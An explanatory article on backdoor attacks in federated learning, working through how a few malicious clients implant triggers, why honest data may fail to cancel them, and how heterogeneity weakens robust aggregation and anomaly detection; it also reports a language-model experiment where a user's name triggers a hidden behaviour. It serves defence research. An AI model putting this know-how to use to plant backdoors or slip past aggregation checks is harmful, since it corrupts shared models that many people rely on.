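# Backdoor triggers as spurious features in federated learning, and defence by invariant features

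## What are federated learning, heterogeneous clients and backdoor triggers?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server combines those changes into a new shared model. The name and the standard algorithm come from a Google team, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their motivating example was phones, which hold photos and typed text that make good training data but are often too private to collect.

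Federated learning is open to attack because nobody checks what data a participant trains on. An attacker who controls a few participants can train their copies of the model to associate some feature of the input, called a trigger, with a label the attacker chooses. If the shared model still has this association after averaging, it has a backdoor. It behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's label when the trigger appears. One family of defences relies on the fact that a trigger predicts its label only in the attacker's data, while the features worth learning predict their labels in nearly every participant's data.

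### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current parameters $w$. Client $i$ then trains on its own $n_i$ examples by gradient descent, which means nudging the parameters again and again in the direction that lowers the model's error, and ends with its own version $w_i$. It returns the client update $u_i = w_i - w$. With $S$ for the set of selected clients and $n_S$ for the number of examples they hold between them, the server computes

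$$w^{\text{new}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\, u_i .$$

This method is called federated averaging. A positive entry in an update raises the corresponding parameter, and a negative entry lowers it. Some papers, including *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2022), define the update with the opposite sign, as $w - w_i$. The server then subtracts the update, which gives the same new model.

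Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, and their updates to one parameter are +0.02, +0.02 and −0.10. Their weights in the average are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the parameter moves by 0.012 + 0.006 − 0.010 = +0.008. The parameter still moves in the direction of the two larger clients' updates, but the smallest client's update reduces the movement to less than half of their +0.02.

The weights follow from what the training is meant to minimise. Let $F_i(w)$ be the average loss on client $i$'s data, loss being a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and let $n$ be the number of examples across all clients. The target is

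$$F(w) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} F_i(w),$$

which equals the average loss over all the examples as if they lay in one pile. The malicious clients' examples lie in that pile too, and this is what allows a trigger to gain weight in the shared model.

If every client took part and made one gradient step on all its data, the averaged update would be exactly a gradient step on $F$. Federated averaging gives up this equality by letting clients take many local steps before they report. It does so because communication is the bottleneck, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with one synchronised step per round. Averaging separately trained networks does not always produce a good network, however. McMahan and colleagues got a bad one when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters. When the two started from the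 same parameters and trained on separate sets of 600 images, their average had a lower loss on the whole training set than either model alone. The second case is the relevant one for federated averaging, because clients start every round from a common $w$.

The server, then, receives updates and example counts, and never the examples. This protects privacy only in part. An update cannot contain more information than the data behind it, but it can contain a good deal: with a simple model that takes word counts as input, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the combined update and nothing about any single one. As Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, point out, this also makes it impossible for the server to inspect individual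 clients' models, and any defence that compares one client with another needs just that. (The first author of the 2020 paper is Hongyi Wang, and of the 2022 paper Xiaoyang Wang.)

### How honest clients differ

Textbook learning theory assumes that all examples are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). Even honest clients break this assumption, because each client's data reflect a particular user or place. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-i.i.d. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) classifies the differences between clients by which part of a client's distribution $P_i(x, y)$ varies, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the label.

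Under label skew, clients differ in how often each label occurs. For example, kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos, and hardly anywhere else. Under feature skew, clients differ in what the inputs look like, but the right label for any given input stays the same. For example, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. Feature skew is easy to obtain from real data, and *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) does so by giving each client the characters of different writers. The two kinds of skew often occur together. In *Modular Federated Learning*, Vicente et al. (2025) imagine identical security cameras over gardens in different countries. The objects in view differ, and one camera will probably never film a cactus, so its data have no cactus label.

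Two further kinds of heterogeneity make attackers harder to identify. Inputs with the same label can look different from client to client, as parked cars do where it snows. Clients can also give the same input different labels because people disagree, for instance about whether a sentence sounds positive, so a client whose labels contradict everyone else's may be honest. Kairouz and colleagues consider a single shared model reasonable in principle for feature skew, but they think some tailoring to each client may be essential where honest labels conflict.

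Researchers seldom have real client data, so they split an ordinary dataset unevenly among simulated clients. They usually draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose samples are sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew one such set for each of 100 clients and gave each client 500 images in those proportions from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the split is. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, all clients receive the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client receives images of only one class. Skew lowers accuracy even without an attacker. In the most uneven settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for ordinary training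 on pooled data, though a change to the server's update rule recovered most of the loss.

The split is still common. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning large models, uses it with $\alpha = 0.5$ and describes the result as severe heterogeneity. For a set of mathematics problems, which have no classes, the paper uses the type of problem in place of the label.

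But the same $\alpha$ can produce different amounts of skew in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ equally among the ten classes, while the 2026 paper gives each class the whole of it, so a value of 0.5 in the 2026 paper matches 5 in Hsu and colleagues' scheme. A class makes up 10% of a client's data on average. At $\alpha = 0.5$, by the standard variance formula for the Dirichlet distribution, its share typically differs from that average by about 12 percentage points in the 2026 paper's scheme and about 24 in Hsu and colleagues'. Hongyi Wang and colleagues instead draw, for each class, how its images are divided among the clients, so clients also end up with different amounts of data.

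The 2024 version of Xiaoyang Wang and colleagues' paper wrongly labels a split with $\alpha = 1.0$ "i.i.d.", because at that value a class's share still deviates by 9 percentage points or more. A Dirichlet split of this sort also produces only label skew. It does not make one client's aeroplanes look different from another's, so experiments that rely on it are weak evidence about feature skew.

### Triggers and the attacker's aims

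The recurring example in this literature comes from *Attack of the Tails*. Hongyi Wang and colleagues collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which are largely blue, and labelled them "truck". CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes but no Southwest ones, so honest clients who hold CIFAR-10 images have no examples that directly contradict the false label. The blue livery is the trigger, and "truck" is the target label, which the attacker ties to the trigger.

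A trigger can be a rare object or a small pattern of pixels. An attacker who uses a pixel pattern must add it to every image that the finished model is meant to get wrong. This step is unnecessary when the trigger is a feature that already exists in the world. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) uses several such features, including green cars, which appear in 30 CIFAR images, and cars with racing stripes, which appear in 21.

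Two measurements describe the outcome of a backdoor attack. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model gives the target label. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. If a model classifies 8,000 of 10,000 ordinary photographs correctly and labels 140 of 200 blue aeroplanes as trucks, its clean accuracy is 80% and its attack success rate is 70%. Someone who tests it only on ordinary photographs will see only the clean accuracy. A defence should be judged on both measurements, because a server could always reduce the attack success rate to zero by making the model useless.

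An attacker usually also wants clean accuracy to stay high, because a model that fails at its ordinary job attracts attention, as does a client whose update would make it fail. Hongyi Wang and colleagues define the attacker's objective as combined accuracy on ordinary examples with their true labels and trigger examples with the target label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor had little or no effect on the shared model's performance on its main task. They attributed this to the diversity of the clients' data, in which the backdoor images are a tiny fraction.

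The threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, also covers how many clients the attacker controls and how it can use them. Xiaoyang Wang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of all clients are malicious. A defence that relies on what most clients have in common needs some such limit, because otherwise the attacker's clients could be the majority. Attacks can succeed with far fewer, and those in *Attack of the Tails* worked with 0.5% to 1% of clients under the attacker's control. The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues tests its defence against 10% or 20%, and its analysis allows all the malicious clients to work together on one trigger. A weaker attacker can replace the data on its clients but trains on them in the normal way, while a stronger one can send the server any parameters it likes. In both cases the server is honest and cannot look at any client's data.

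### Spurious and invariant features

Most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier trained on them can lower its loss by treating a green background as evidence for "cow". This fails when the cow is on a beach, whereas the animal's shape would work in both places. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in some environments but not in others. The shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. An environment is one of several data distributions, such as photographs from inland farms or photographs from the coast. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method based on this distinction, and it uses differences between environments to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

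Both definitions depend on the environments considered. If every photographer works inland, grass will appear to be an invariant feature, and more data from the same farms will not correct the error.

In federated learning each client can serve as an environment, and Xiaoyang Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a score. They take a task with two labels and let $\mu_{i,k}$ describe how feature $k$ relates to the label on client $i$: positive if the feature tends to be high for the first label and low for the second, negative if the reverse holds, and zero if the feature carries no information. With $N$ clients, the invariance of the feature is

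$$p_k = \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}(\mu_{i,k}) \right| .$$

If the animal's shape points to "cow" on all 100 clients, it scores 1. If grass points to "cow" on 70 clients and away from it on the other 30, it scores 0.4. The score is looser than the definition in words because it depends only on direction. A feature that points the same way on every client scores 1, even if it predicts the label strongly on some clients and barely on others.

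A trigger fits the definition of a spurious feature because it predicts the target label only on the malicious clients. For example, if 20 of 100 clients are malicious and blue paint is unrelated to the label "truck" on the other 80, the paint scores 0.2.

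## How does a trigger that only malicious clients teach gain weight in the shared model?

A few clients can teach the shared model a trigger because federated averaging takes the mean of the updates, regardless of how many clients agree on a direction. If eight clients of ten send 0 for some parameter and two send +0.5, the parameter rises by 0.1. How much further it rises depends on what the honest clients send once it is no longer zero. The first version of Xiaoyang Wang and colleagues' paper, from 2022, studies this in a model small enough to work through by hand.

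### A model with a single weight

The model is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. Labels are 0 and 1, both equally common, and 1 is the target label. Suppose for now that the trigger is the only feature, with value $x$ and weight $w$. The model's probability for label 1 is then $s(wx)$, where

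$$s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A score of zero means 50%, and a positive score favours the target label.

On each client, $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $(2y-1)m$, which is $+m$ for label 1 and $-m$ for label 0. Malicious clients have a positive $m$, so a high $x$ goes with the target label in their data. On honest clients, $m = 0$ and $x$ is independent of the label.

For one example, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to $w$ is $x\,(s(wx) - y)$. Gradient descent moves against the slope. With a step of size 1 over all its data, a client therefore sends the update

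$$u(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[x\,(y - s(wx))\big].$$

At $w = 0$ the model gives every input a probability of 50%, so $y - s(wx)$ is $+\tfrac12$ for label 1 and $-\tfrac12$ for label 0. The average is

$$u(0) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot m + \tfrac12 \cdot \big(-\tfrac12\big)\cdot(-m) = \frac{m}{2}.$$

A malicious client with $m = 1$ sends +0.5. An honest client sends 0 because the weight is already at the honest clients' optimum, so their updates do not counteract the malicious one at this point.

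After the first round the weight is positive, and the honest clients' updates change. On their data $x$ and $y$ are independent and $x$ averages zero, so the term with $y$ drops out:

$$u_{\text{honest}}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[x\,s(wx)\big] = -\,w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s'(wx)\big].$$

The second step uses Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions. The slope of $s$, written $s'$, is always positive and never exceeds ¼, so the update is negative whenever $w$ is positive. This opposing gradient arises because the trigger is noise for honest clients, so their loss rises when the model starts to base predictions on it. For small weights the update is about $-w/4$, so it is weakest when the trigger is starting to gain weight.

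These signs differ from those in one theorem of the 2022 paper, which gives the gradient of the loss the same sign as $m$ when the weight is zero or points the wrong way. The correct sign is the opposite one, and the paper's own proof reaches it whenever the weight is not zero. With the stated sign, training would push the weight away from the direction that predicts the label. The part of the theorem about honest clients, for whom $m = 0$, is correct.

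### Noise on honest clients, or nothing at all

In a hypothetical federation of ten clients with equally many examples, two are malicious and have $m = 1$. The best weight for a malicious client alone is 2, because by Bayes' rule the true probability of label 1 given $x$ is $s(2mx)$. The final shared weight depends on the other eight clients' data.

If they see the feature as noise of unit variance, the weight settles where the two pushes cancel:

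$$0.2\,u_{\text{malicious}}(w) + 0.8\,u_{\text{honest}}(w) = 0 .$$

Solving this numerically gives $w \approx 0.345$. When $w$ is small, it is approximately $2\rho m/(1+\rho m^2)$, where $\rho$ is the malicious share of the examples. This approximation gives 0.33 here, and 0.02 if only one client in a hundred is malicious. So when the feature varies on honest clients, the backdoor weakens as the malicious share falls.

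Now suppose the feature $x$ is 0 in every honest example, as a livery would be if no honest client had a photograph of it. The honest update contains the factor $x$, so it is 0 at every value of $w$ and does not counteract the malicious updates. The weight therefore climbs to 2, the value it would reach if the attacker owned all the data, and the malicious share affects only how long this takes.

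| Weight $w$ | Malicious update | Honest update, feature is noise | Average, feature is noise | Average, feature always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.500 | 0 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| 0.345 | +0.335 | −0.084 | 0 | +0.067 |
| 1 | +0.125 | −0.207 | −0.140 | +0.025 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.303 | −0.242 | 0 |

These figures assume one gradient step per round, whereas federated averaging lets clients take many. In the extreme case, each client trains until its own weight stops changing and then reports it. Malicious clients end at 2. If the feature is noise for the honest clients, they end at 0, so the average is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 after one round and stays there, a little above the optimum for the pooled data. If the feature is always 0 for the honest clients, their weights don't change during training. The gap between the shared weight and 2 then shrinks by a fifth each round, giving weights of 0.40, 0.72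 and 0.98 after the first three rounds, and the weight passes 1 in the fourth. With only 2 malicious clients in 1,000, the weight still passes 1, but not until the 347th round.

After the attacker leaves, the backdoor soon fades if the feature appears as noise in honest clients' data, because each gradient step removes about a quarter of the weight when the weight is small. If honest clients never see the feature, the weight stays unchanged for the rest of training.

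This analysis assumes an attacker that alters its data but trains normally. An attacker that can send arbitrary updates can push the trigger's weight past either resting point. The analysis also assumes that all honest clients are alike, but differences among them can help or hinder the trigger.

### Honest features compete with the trigger

A positive weight on the trigger does not yet make a working backdoor, because other features have a say in the prediction. Write $h$ for the combined score of all the honest features, so that the total score is $h + wx$. Suppose the shape of an aeroplane gives $h = -3$, which on its own means a probability of about 5% for "truck". The trigger changes the predicted label only if

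$$wx > 3 .$$

With $w = 0.345$, a trigger of ordinary size ($x = 1$) moves the score from −3 to −2.655, and the model still predicts "aeroplane". To change the prediction, the attacker would need a trigger almost nine times as strong, compared with just over 1.5 times as strong when $w = 2$. Wang and colleagues likewise note that an attacker may enlarge the trigger at test time, once the model is deployed, and that a weight near zero limits what the attacker gains.

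Honest features therefore protect individual predictions. During training, however, they also weaken the opposing gradient. With their score included, it becomes

$$u_{\text{honest}}(w) = -\,w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s'(h + wx)\big],$$

and the slope $s'$ is steep only near a total score of zero. It is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Once the honest features classify an example with confidence, a little noise from the trigger hardly changes the probability, and the honest client's loss hardly rises.

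On malicious clients, the honest features instead increase the update to the trigger's weight. Suppose an example carries the trigger at $x = 1$ and the false label "truck", while its shape contributes −3. The model is badly wrong about this example, so the update is $1 - s(w - 3)$, or 0.95 at $w = 0$, nearly twice the 0.5 in the model without honest features. It falls to 0.5 only at $w = 3$, where the trigger cancels the shape's contribution.

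Suppose a fifth of all examples are of this kind, honest examples score 3 in favour of their true label, and the weights on the honest features stay fixed. If the trigger is unit-variance noise on honest clients, the two pushes balance at about $w = 2.2$, more than six times the earlier value. An ordinary trigger still fails, since 2.2 is less than 3, but a trigger 1.4 times as strong succeeds. If the trigger never occurs on honest clients, the malicious push stays positive at every weight, and the trigger outweighs the shape after enough rounds.

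In real training the honest weights would not stay fixed. The model can also fit a false label by giving less weight to the shape, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a similar competition between features occurred in one of their experiments, where a variant of their defence suppressed useful features and the attack on a set of tweets succeeded more often. The same variant still blocked the attack on CIFAR-10.

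The 2022 paper also simulates a model with one honest feature and one trigger, on ten clients of which two are malicious. The attack reduced accuracy on ordinary examples from about 100% to 96%, and within 50 rounds the trigger had gained weight under every aggregation rule except the one the paper proposes. But the paper's description of the data cannot be right. It gives the trigger a mean of 1 on malicious clients for both labels, and by the formula for $u(0)$ such a feature receives no update at weight zero. It also gives the honest feature a negative variance for one label. The simulation probably used a trigger that depended on the label. In that case, the result agrees with the calculation above but is not independent evidence for it.

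### Flat directions in neural networks

A neural network spreads what it learns about the blue-paint trigger over many parameters, so the counterpart of $w$ is a direction in parameter space, meaning a fixed combination of changes to those parameters. A direction is flat if honest clients' loss barely changes along it. When the trigger feature is always 0 in honest clients' data, $w$ is a perfectly flat direction for them because changing it doesn't affect their loss.

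Wang and colleagues put flatness at the centre of the published version of their paper, which appeared in 2024. They define a $\gamma$-flat region as a connected set of parameter values around a minimum in which the gradient, measured along certain directions, is never larger than $\gamma$. Suppose the honest clients hold $n_H$ examples between them and a malicious client holds $n'$. Its update then determines which way a parameter moves as soon as its size exceeds

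$$\frac{n_H}{n'}\,\gamma .$$

With 99 honest clients and one malicious client of equal size, the malicious update must be 99 times as large as $\gamma$. If the honest clients' gradient in that direction is at most 0.0001, an update of 0.01 is enough. When the honest loss is flatter in that direction, the attacker can use a smaller update, which stands out less.

Wang and colleagues point out that a flat loss lets parameters move a long way without a noticeable change on ordinary inputs. Flatness is usually welcome, and modern image networks such as ResNet have connections that skip layers, which smooth the loss and make training easier.

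An attacker can make the honest loss even flatter by choosing a trigger that honest clients lack, such as the Southwest livery. If an honest client had correctly labelled photographs of those planes, the growing backdoor would make the model misclassify them, and the client's update would counteract the backdoor. In the linear model, such an example, with $x = 1$ and label 0, contributes $-s(h + w)$ to the update. This effect is stronger than that of noise, because every such example lowers the weight, and by more as the weight grows.

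To check this in a network, Wang and colleagues compared three attacks whose trigger examples had a 0%, 15% or 30% probability of also appearing in the honest clients' data. They plotted the honest loss along the direction in which a malicious update moved the parameters, and along a random direction. The curve was flattest at 0%. At 15% and 30% the curves contained poor local minima, although Wang and colleagues note that gradient descent can still escape from these. The result is in the direction the linear model predicts, but it compares the shapes of curves, each a slice through a space of millions of dimensions. It does not show how much overlap honest clients would need to stop an attack.

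A second piece of evidence is that only 747 of the malicious update's 11,689,512 entries had an absolute value above 0.01. The authors took the small size of the rest as a sign of a flat loss. The count alone does not establish much, because the entries come from a malicious client's update and so bear on the flatness of that client's loss, not the honest clients'. Millions of tiny entries can also add up. If all the others were 0.001, they would form a vector of length about 3.4, compared with 0.27 for 747 entries of 0.01.

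A further test addressed the objection about tiny entries by combining roughly the 1,000 largest entries of the malicious update with an honest client's values for all the others. The combined update had a cosine similarity of 0.983 with the honest update, where 1 means that two updates point in the same direction. Yet it reduced the loss on trigger examples only 3.85% more slowly than the full malicious update. So a small fraction of the parameters produced nearly all of the backdoor's effect, and a server that compared whole updates would have found little difference between the combined update and the honest one. The test used one malicious and one honest update, so the figures may differ for other models and triggers.

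Flat directions cause another difficulty because clients estimate their gradients from limited samples, which makes the estimates noisy. If the true opposing gradient is as large as the standard deviation of the noise, a normally distributed error reverses its sign about 16% of the time. If it is a tenth as large, the sign is wrong about 46% of the time, so almost half of the honest clients accidentally push the trigger's weight up. These errors largely cancel in a plain average over many clients, but they matter more for a defence based on sign agreement, which counts how many clients push a parameter the same way.

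### Why networks learn triggers early

The linear model starts with the trigger as a feature. A network has to learn its features from pixels or words, so the attack also depends on how easily the network can learn to detect the trigger. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* for nine attacks on image classifiers. They added triggers to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a network in the ordinary way, and recorded the average loss on triggered and clean images separately.

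For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on triggered images than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six attacks, the loss on triggered images was almost zero after two epochs. The slower three were SIG, which lays a wave pattern over the whole image, and two attacks that work on the network's internal features. The paper attributes the faster learning to the trigger being one explicit pattern tied to one label, while an ordinary class contains hard examples that take many epochs to fit.

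They also report that stronger attacks are learned faster, but this holds only approximately. Of the three slower attacks, one was the weakest of the nine, with an attack success rate of 88.5%, but the other two reached more than 99%. The loss on triggered images fell faster when a larger share of the images carried a trigger, as expected from the linear model. Still, of six attacks they tried at different shares, four came close to a 100% success rate with triggers on only 0.5% of the images, which is 250 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

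Later work mostly agrees, with exceptions that depend on the trigger and the training method. *DLP* (2024) also found higher accuracy on triggered than on clean images early in training, and explains this by attackers' tendency to choose patterns that are easy to learn. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, found the effect in most cases, and it grew with the share of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger. But for BadNets, an early attack that uses a small fixed pattern, the loss on triggered examples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, though the network still learned the backdoor well in the end. Li and colleagues had cited earlier work in which networks were at first more accurate on clean examples, and they attributed that result to its reliance on simple BadNets attacks.

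Early learning is therefore common, but a backdoor does not depend on it. *BackdoorBench* also suggests that triggered examples behave differently from clean ones because they all push the network towards the same class, which makes their updates more concentrated, while clean examples push towards many classes. The linear model has the same property, since every malicious example with the false label pushes the trigger's weight up.

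How easily a network learns a trigger depends on what else it has to learn and also on how it is trained. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) compared ordinary supervised training with contrastive learning, in which a network learns which images are alike without using labels. In supervised training, the loss fell faster on poisoned data than on clean data for all three image datasets. The gap was especially wide on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and is harder to learn. In contrastive training, the two loss curves were much harder to tell apart.

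These experiments trained a network on a single dataset, without federated averaging, so they are a fair guide only to how a malicious client trains locally. In federated learning, what that client has learned must also persist after its update is averaged with the honest ones. Those honest updates can strongly counteract even an easily learned trigger if the honest clients' data contain the same feature with other labels.

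### Spare capacity

A model also needs spare capacity to fit the trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines the memorisation capacity of a class of models that contains a perfect classifier for the honest task. This is the largest number of extra sets of inputs that a model from the class could label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the perfect classifier on ordinary inputs with probability 1. For backdoors, the relevant sets contain inputs to which the attacker has added a permitted trigger, one that leaves the true label of ordinary inputs unchanged.

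They prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity is at least 1 and cannot if it is 0. If the capacity is $k$, an attacker can install $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once. The proofs cover tasks with two labels and a learner that picks any model with the lowest error on its training data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the definition and the results.

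In a linear classifier, the spare capacity comes from directions in which ordinary inputs do not vary. If inputs have $d$ features but ordinary inputs vary in only $s$ independent directions, with $s$ smaller than $d$, the memorisation capacity is at least $d - s$, one for each unused direction. For example, if one corner pixel is black in every ordinary photograph, the classifier can put any weight on that pixel without changing its answer for those photographs. The trigger that is always 0 on honest clients is a feature of this kind.

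The capacity drops to zero when ordinary inputs fill the space. For example, if the inputs cover a disc and a straight line through the centre divides the two labels, tilting the line even slightly to fit a trigger misclassifies a wedge of ordinary points. The situation is similar when the trigger feature appears as noise in honest clients' data, because those data also vary in the trigger's direction.

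Yet in that case the trigger still gained a weight of 0.345. The two results are compatible because Manoj and Blum count a backdoor as successful only if some model fits both the clean and the poisoned examples without error, whereas logistic regression balances its fit to one against its fit to the other. When capacity is zero, a backdoor must reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, but training can still give the trigger a nonzero weight.

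Practical attacks can lower accuracy on clean data. In the experiments of Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a network trained on clean data had 89.1% clean accuracy, and networks trained under ten different attacks averaged 83.6%. Those attacks poisoned far more of the data than most attacks would need to.

Capacity can come from a model's flexibility as well as from unused directions. Manoj and Blum give an example in which ordinary inputs cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the true label switches $s$ times along it. If the learner's models may switch up to $d$ times, the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, because each spare pair of switches can make an exception so narrow that ordinary inputs almost never fall into it. Large neural networks are similarly flexible, although the theorems do not measure how much capacity any given network has left over.

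Restricting the model can expose an attack. Manoj and Blum consider a linear learner that limits the size of its weights and requires every training example to lie at least a certain distance from the decision boundary. If the trigger is small compared with that distance and there are enough poisoned examples, no permitted model can meet the requirement on all the training data, and this failure would be a sign that something is wrong. In federated learning, however, honest clients with conflicting data can also make a perfect fit impossible, so the failure would be harder to interpret.

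In this theory, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not depend on the number of clean ones. It grows with the flexibility of the model class and the reliability the attacker wants. So with enough clean data, an attack can succeed even if the poisoned examples are an arbitrarily small fraction of the training set. The final weight in the linear model with an absent trigger was likewise independent of the malicious share. Unlike the linear model, the theory has no rounds, because its learner goes straight to a model that fits all the training data. It therefore does not capture the slow progress of an attacker with few clients.

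In both accounts, clean data without the trigger may fail to weaken a backdoor, but they do not strengthen it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a case in language models where such data did strengthen it. A teacher model was instructed to answer in German and produced lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on a few thousand of these lists still answered in English. When the training data also included number lists for other users, produced by the same teacher without the German instruction, the student answered in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. The linear model cannot produce this effect, because an example in which the trigger is 0 contributes nothing to the trigger's weight. The experiment did not involve federated learning, but it is a reason not to assume that more clean data will dilute a backdoor.

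## How do differences among honest clients' data help or hinder a trigger?

A shared model can learn a trigger even when all honest clients have the same kind of data. In the linear model above, the trigger gained weight even though the eight honest clients were identical. The model learns the trigger because the malicious clients' data differs from everyone else's.

A backdoor can succeed even when honest clients' data differ only by chance. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* tested this case by shuffling EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and giving each client 100 images. With 15% of clients malicious and long training, the attack success rate ended at 98.7% or higher against all nine existing defences in the comparison. The paper attributes this to backdoor leakage, in which a defence removes most malicious updates in each round,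 but the few that get through add up over many rounds.

Differences among honest clients' data can still make the attacker's job easier through some mechanisms and harder through others.

### Who holds the examples that counteract a trigger

When every client takes one gradient step per round and the server averages the results, the round amounts to one step on the pooled data. The trigger then gains the same weight however the honest examples are divided among the honest clients. Differences among honest clients' data matter only if clients take many local steps, the server picks a few clients per round, the server uses a rule other than averaging, or the honest clients as a group lack some kind of example.

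The ten-client federation with two malicious clients illustrates the effect of local steps. Suppose the trigger feature appears as noise in a quarter of the honest examples and is 0 in the rest. Either all eight honest clients hold some of these noisy examples, or two of those clients hold them all. With one gradient step per round, the trigger's weight settles at about 0.80 in both cases.

If each client instead trains until its own weight stops changing, the two cases differ. When the noisy examples are spread evenly, the shared weight is 0.4, as in the earlier calculation. When two clients hold them all, those two return a weight of 0 and the other six return the weight they received. The shared weight then rises from 0.4 to 0.64 to 0.78 and settles at 1.0. The honest clients' combined data are the same in both cases, but the trigger ends up with two and a half times the weight in the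 second because most honest clients have no noisy examples to lower it.

Picking only a few clients per round makes this vary more from round to round. If the server picks five of the ten, it picks neither of the two useful clients in 22% of rounds, and nothing counteracts the malicious updates. In other rounds the two carry more weight than usual, so the effects roughly balance out over time if the steps are small.

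A Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 changes how the same aeroplanes are distributed among clients. It does not create the attacker's best case, which is a feature that no honest client has, such as the Southwest livery. An experiment that varies only the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ therefore provides little evidence about triggers that the honest clients have never seen.

### When honest updates cancel

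Honest clients' updates can also move a parameter in different directions, because a neural network uses the same parameter for many features. If these updates cancel out, a small group of clients that always pushes the parameter in the same direction can determine how it changes.

In this example, two malicious clients each send an update of +0.10 for one parameter, and a positive value strengthens the trigger. The table compares three possible sets of updates from eight honest clients. The median here is the average of the two middle updates. The trimmed mean discards the two largest and two smallest updates and averages the other six.

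| Honest updates | Their average | Average of all ten | Median of all ten | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 from each client | −0.03 | −0.004 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| +0.09, −0.12, +0.06, −0.13, +0.03, −0.09, +0.02, −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.004 | +0.025 | +0.002 |
| +0.09, −0.10, +0.07, −0.08, +0.05, −0.06, +0.04, −0.05 | −0.005 | +0.016 | +0.045 | +0.023 |

Disagreement among honest clients does not by itself change the plain average. The first two rows have the same honest average, and the parameter moves by −0.004 in both. The plain average moves in the attackers' direction only in the third row, where the honest updates nearly cancel.

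The median and the trimmed mean are more fragile. The malicious updates don't affect them when the honest clients agree, but both turn positive in the second row, even though the honest updates are still negative on average. The trimmed mean discards both malicious values in that row, but comes out positive because it also discards the two most negative honest values.

This weakness also appears in trained models, even without an attacker. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained models on the handwritten digits of MNIST with 20 honest clients. The clients held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while taking the median of each parameter reached 80.4% and Krum, which selects the single update closest to its neighbours, reached 89.9%. When the clients'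 data were alike, both rules had come within about a percentage point of plain averaging. When the data differed, models trained with these rules learned the most common digits but mostly failed to learn the others.

An attacker can exploit differences in honest clients' data while sending updates that look normal. When clients' data were dissimilar and 5 of 25 clients merely copied one honest client's updates, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, compared with 92.7% with plain averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, averages randomly chosen groups of updates before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, accuracy recovered to 78.6% with the median and 53.2% with Krum. However, one malicious update contaminates its whole group, so the malicious share of the rule's inputs can double.

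These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary digits, without a trigger. They confirm that disagreement among honest clients weakens robust rules, but the conclusion that this lets a backdoor succeed depends on the arithmetic alone.

### Malicious updates among dissimilar honest ones

Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest. Such updates are easy to find in the first row of the table, where eight clients send −0.03 and two send +0.10. In the second row, the honest updates range from −0.13 to +0.09, so +0.10 barely stands out.

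Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, observed the same overlap in neural networks. They used cosine similarity to compare the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous shared model. As label skew increased, honest clients' models became less similar to the shared model, and could become less similar to it than the malicious clients' models. A server that rejected the least similar models would then reject honest ones.

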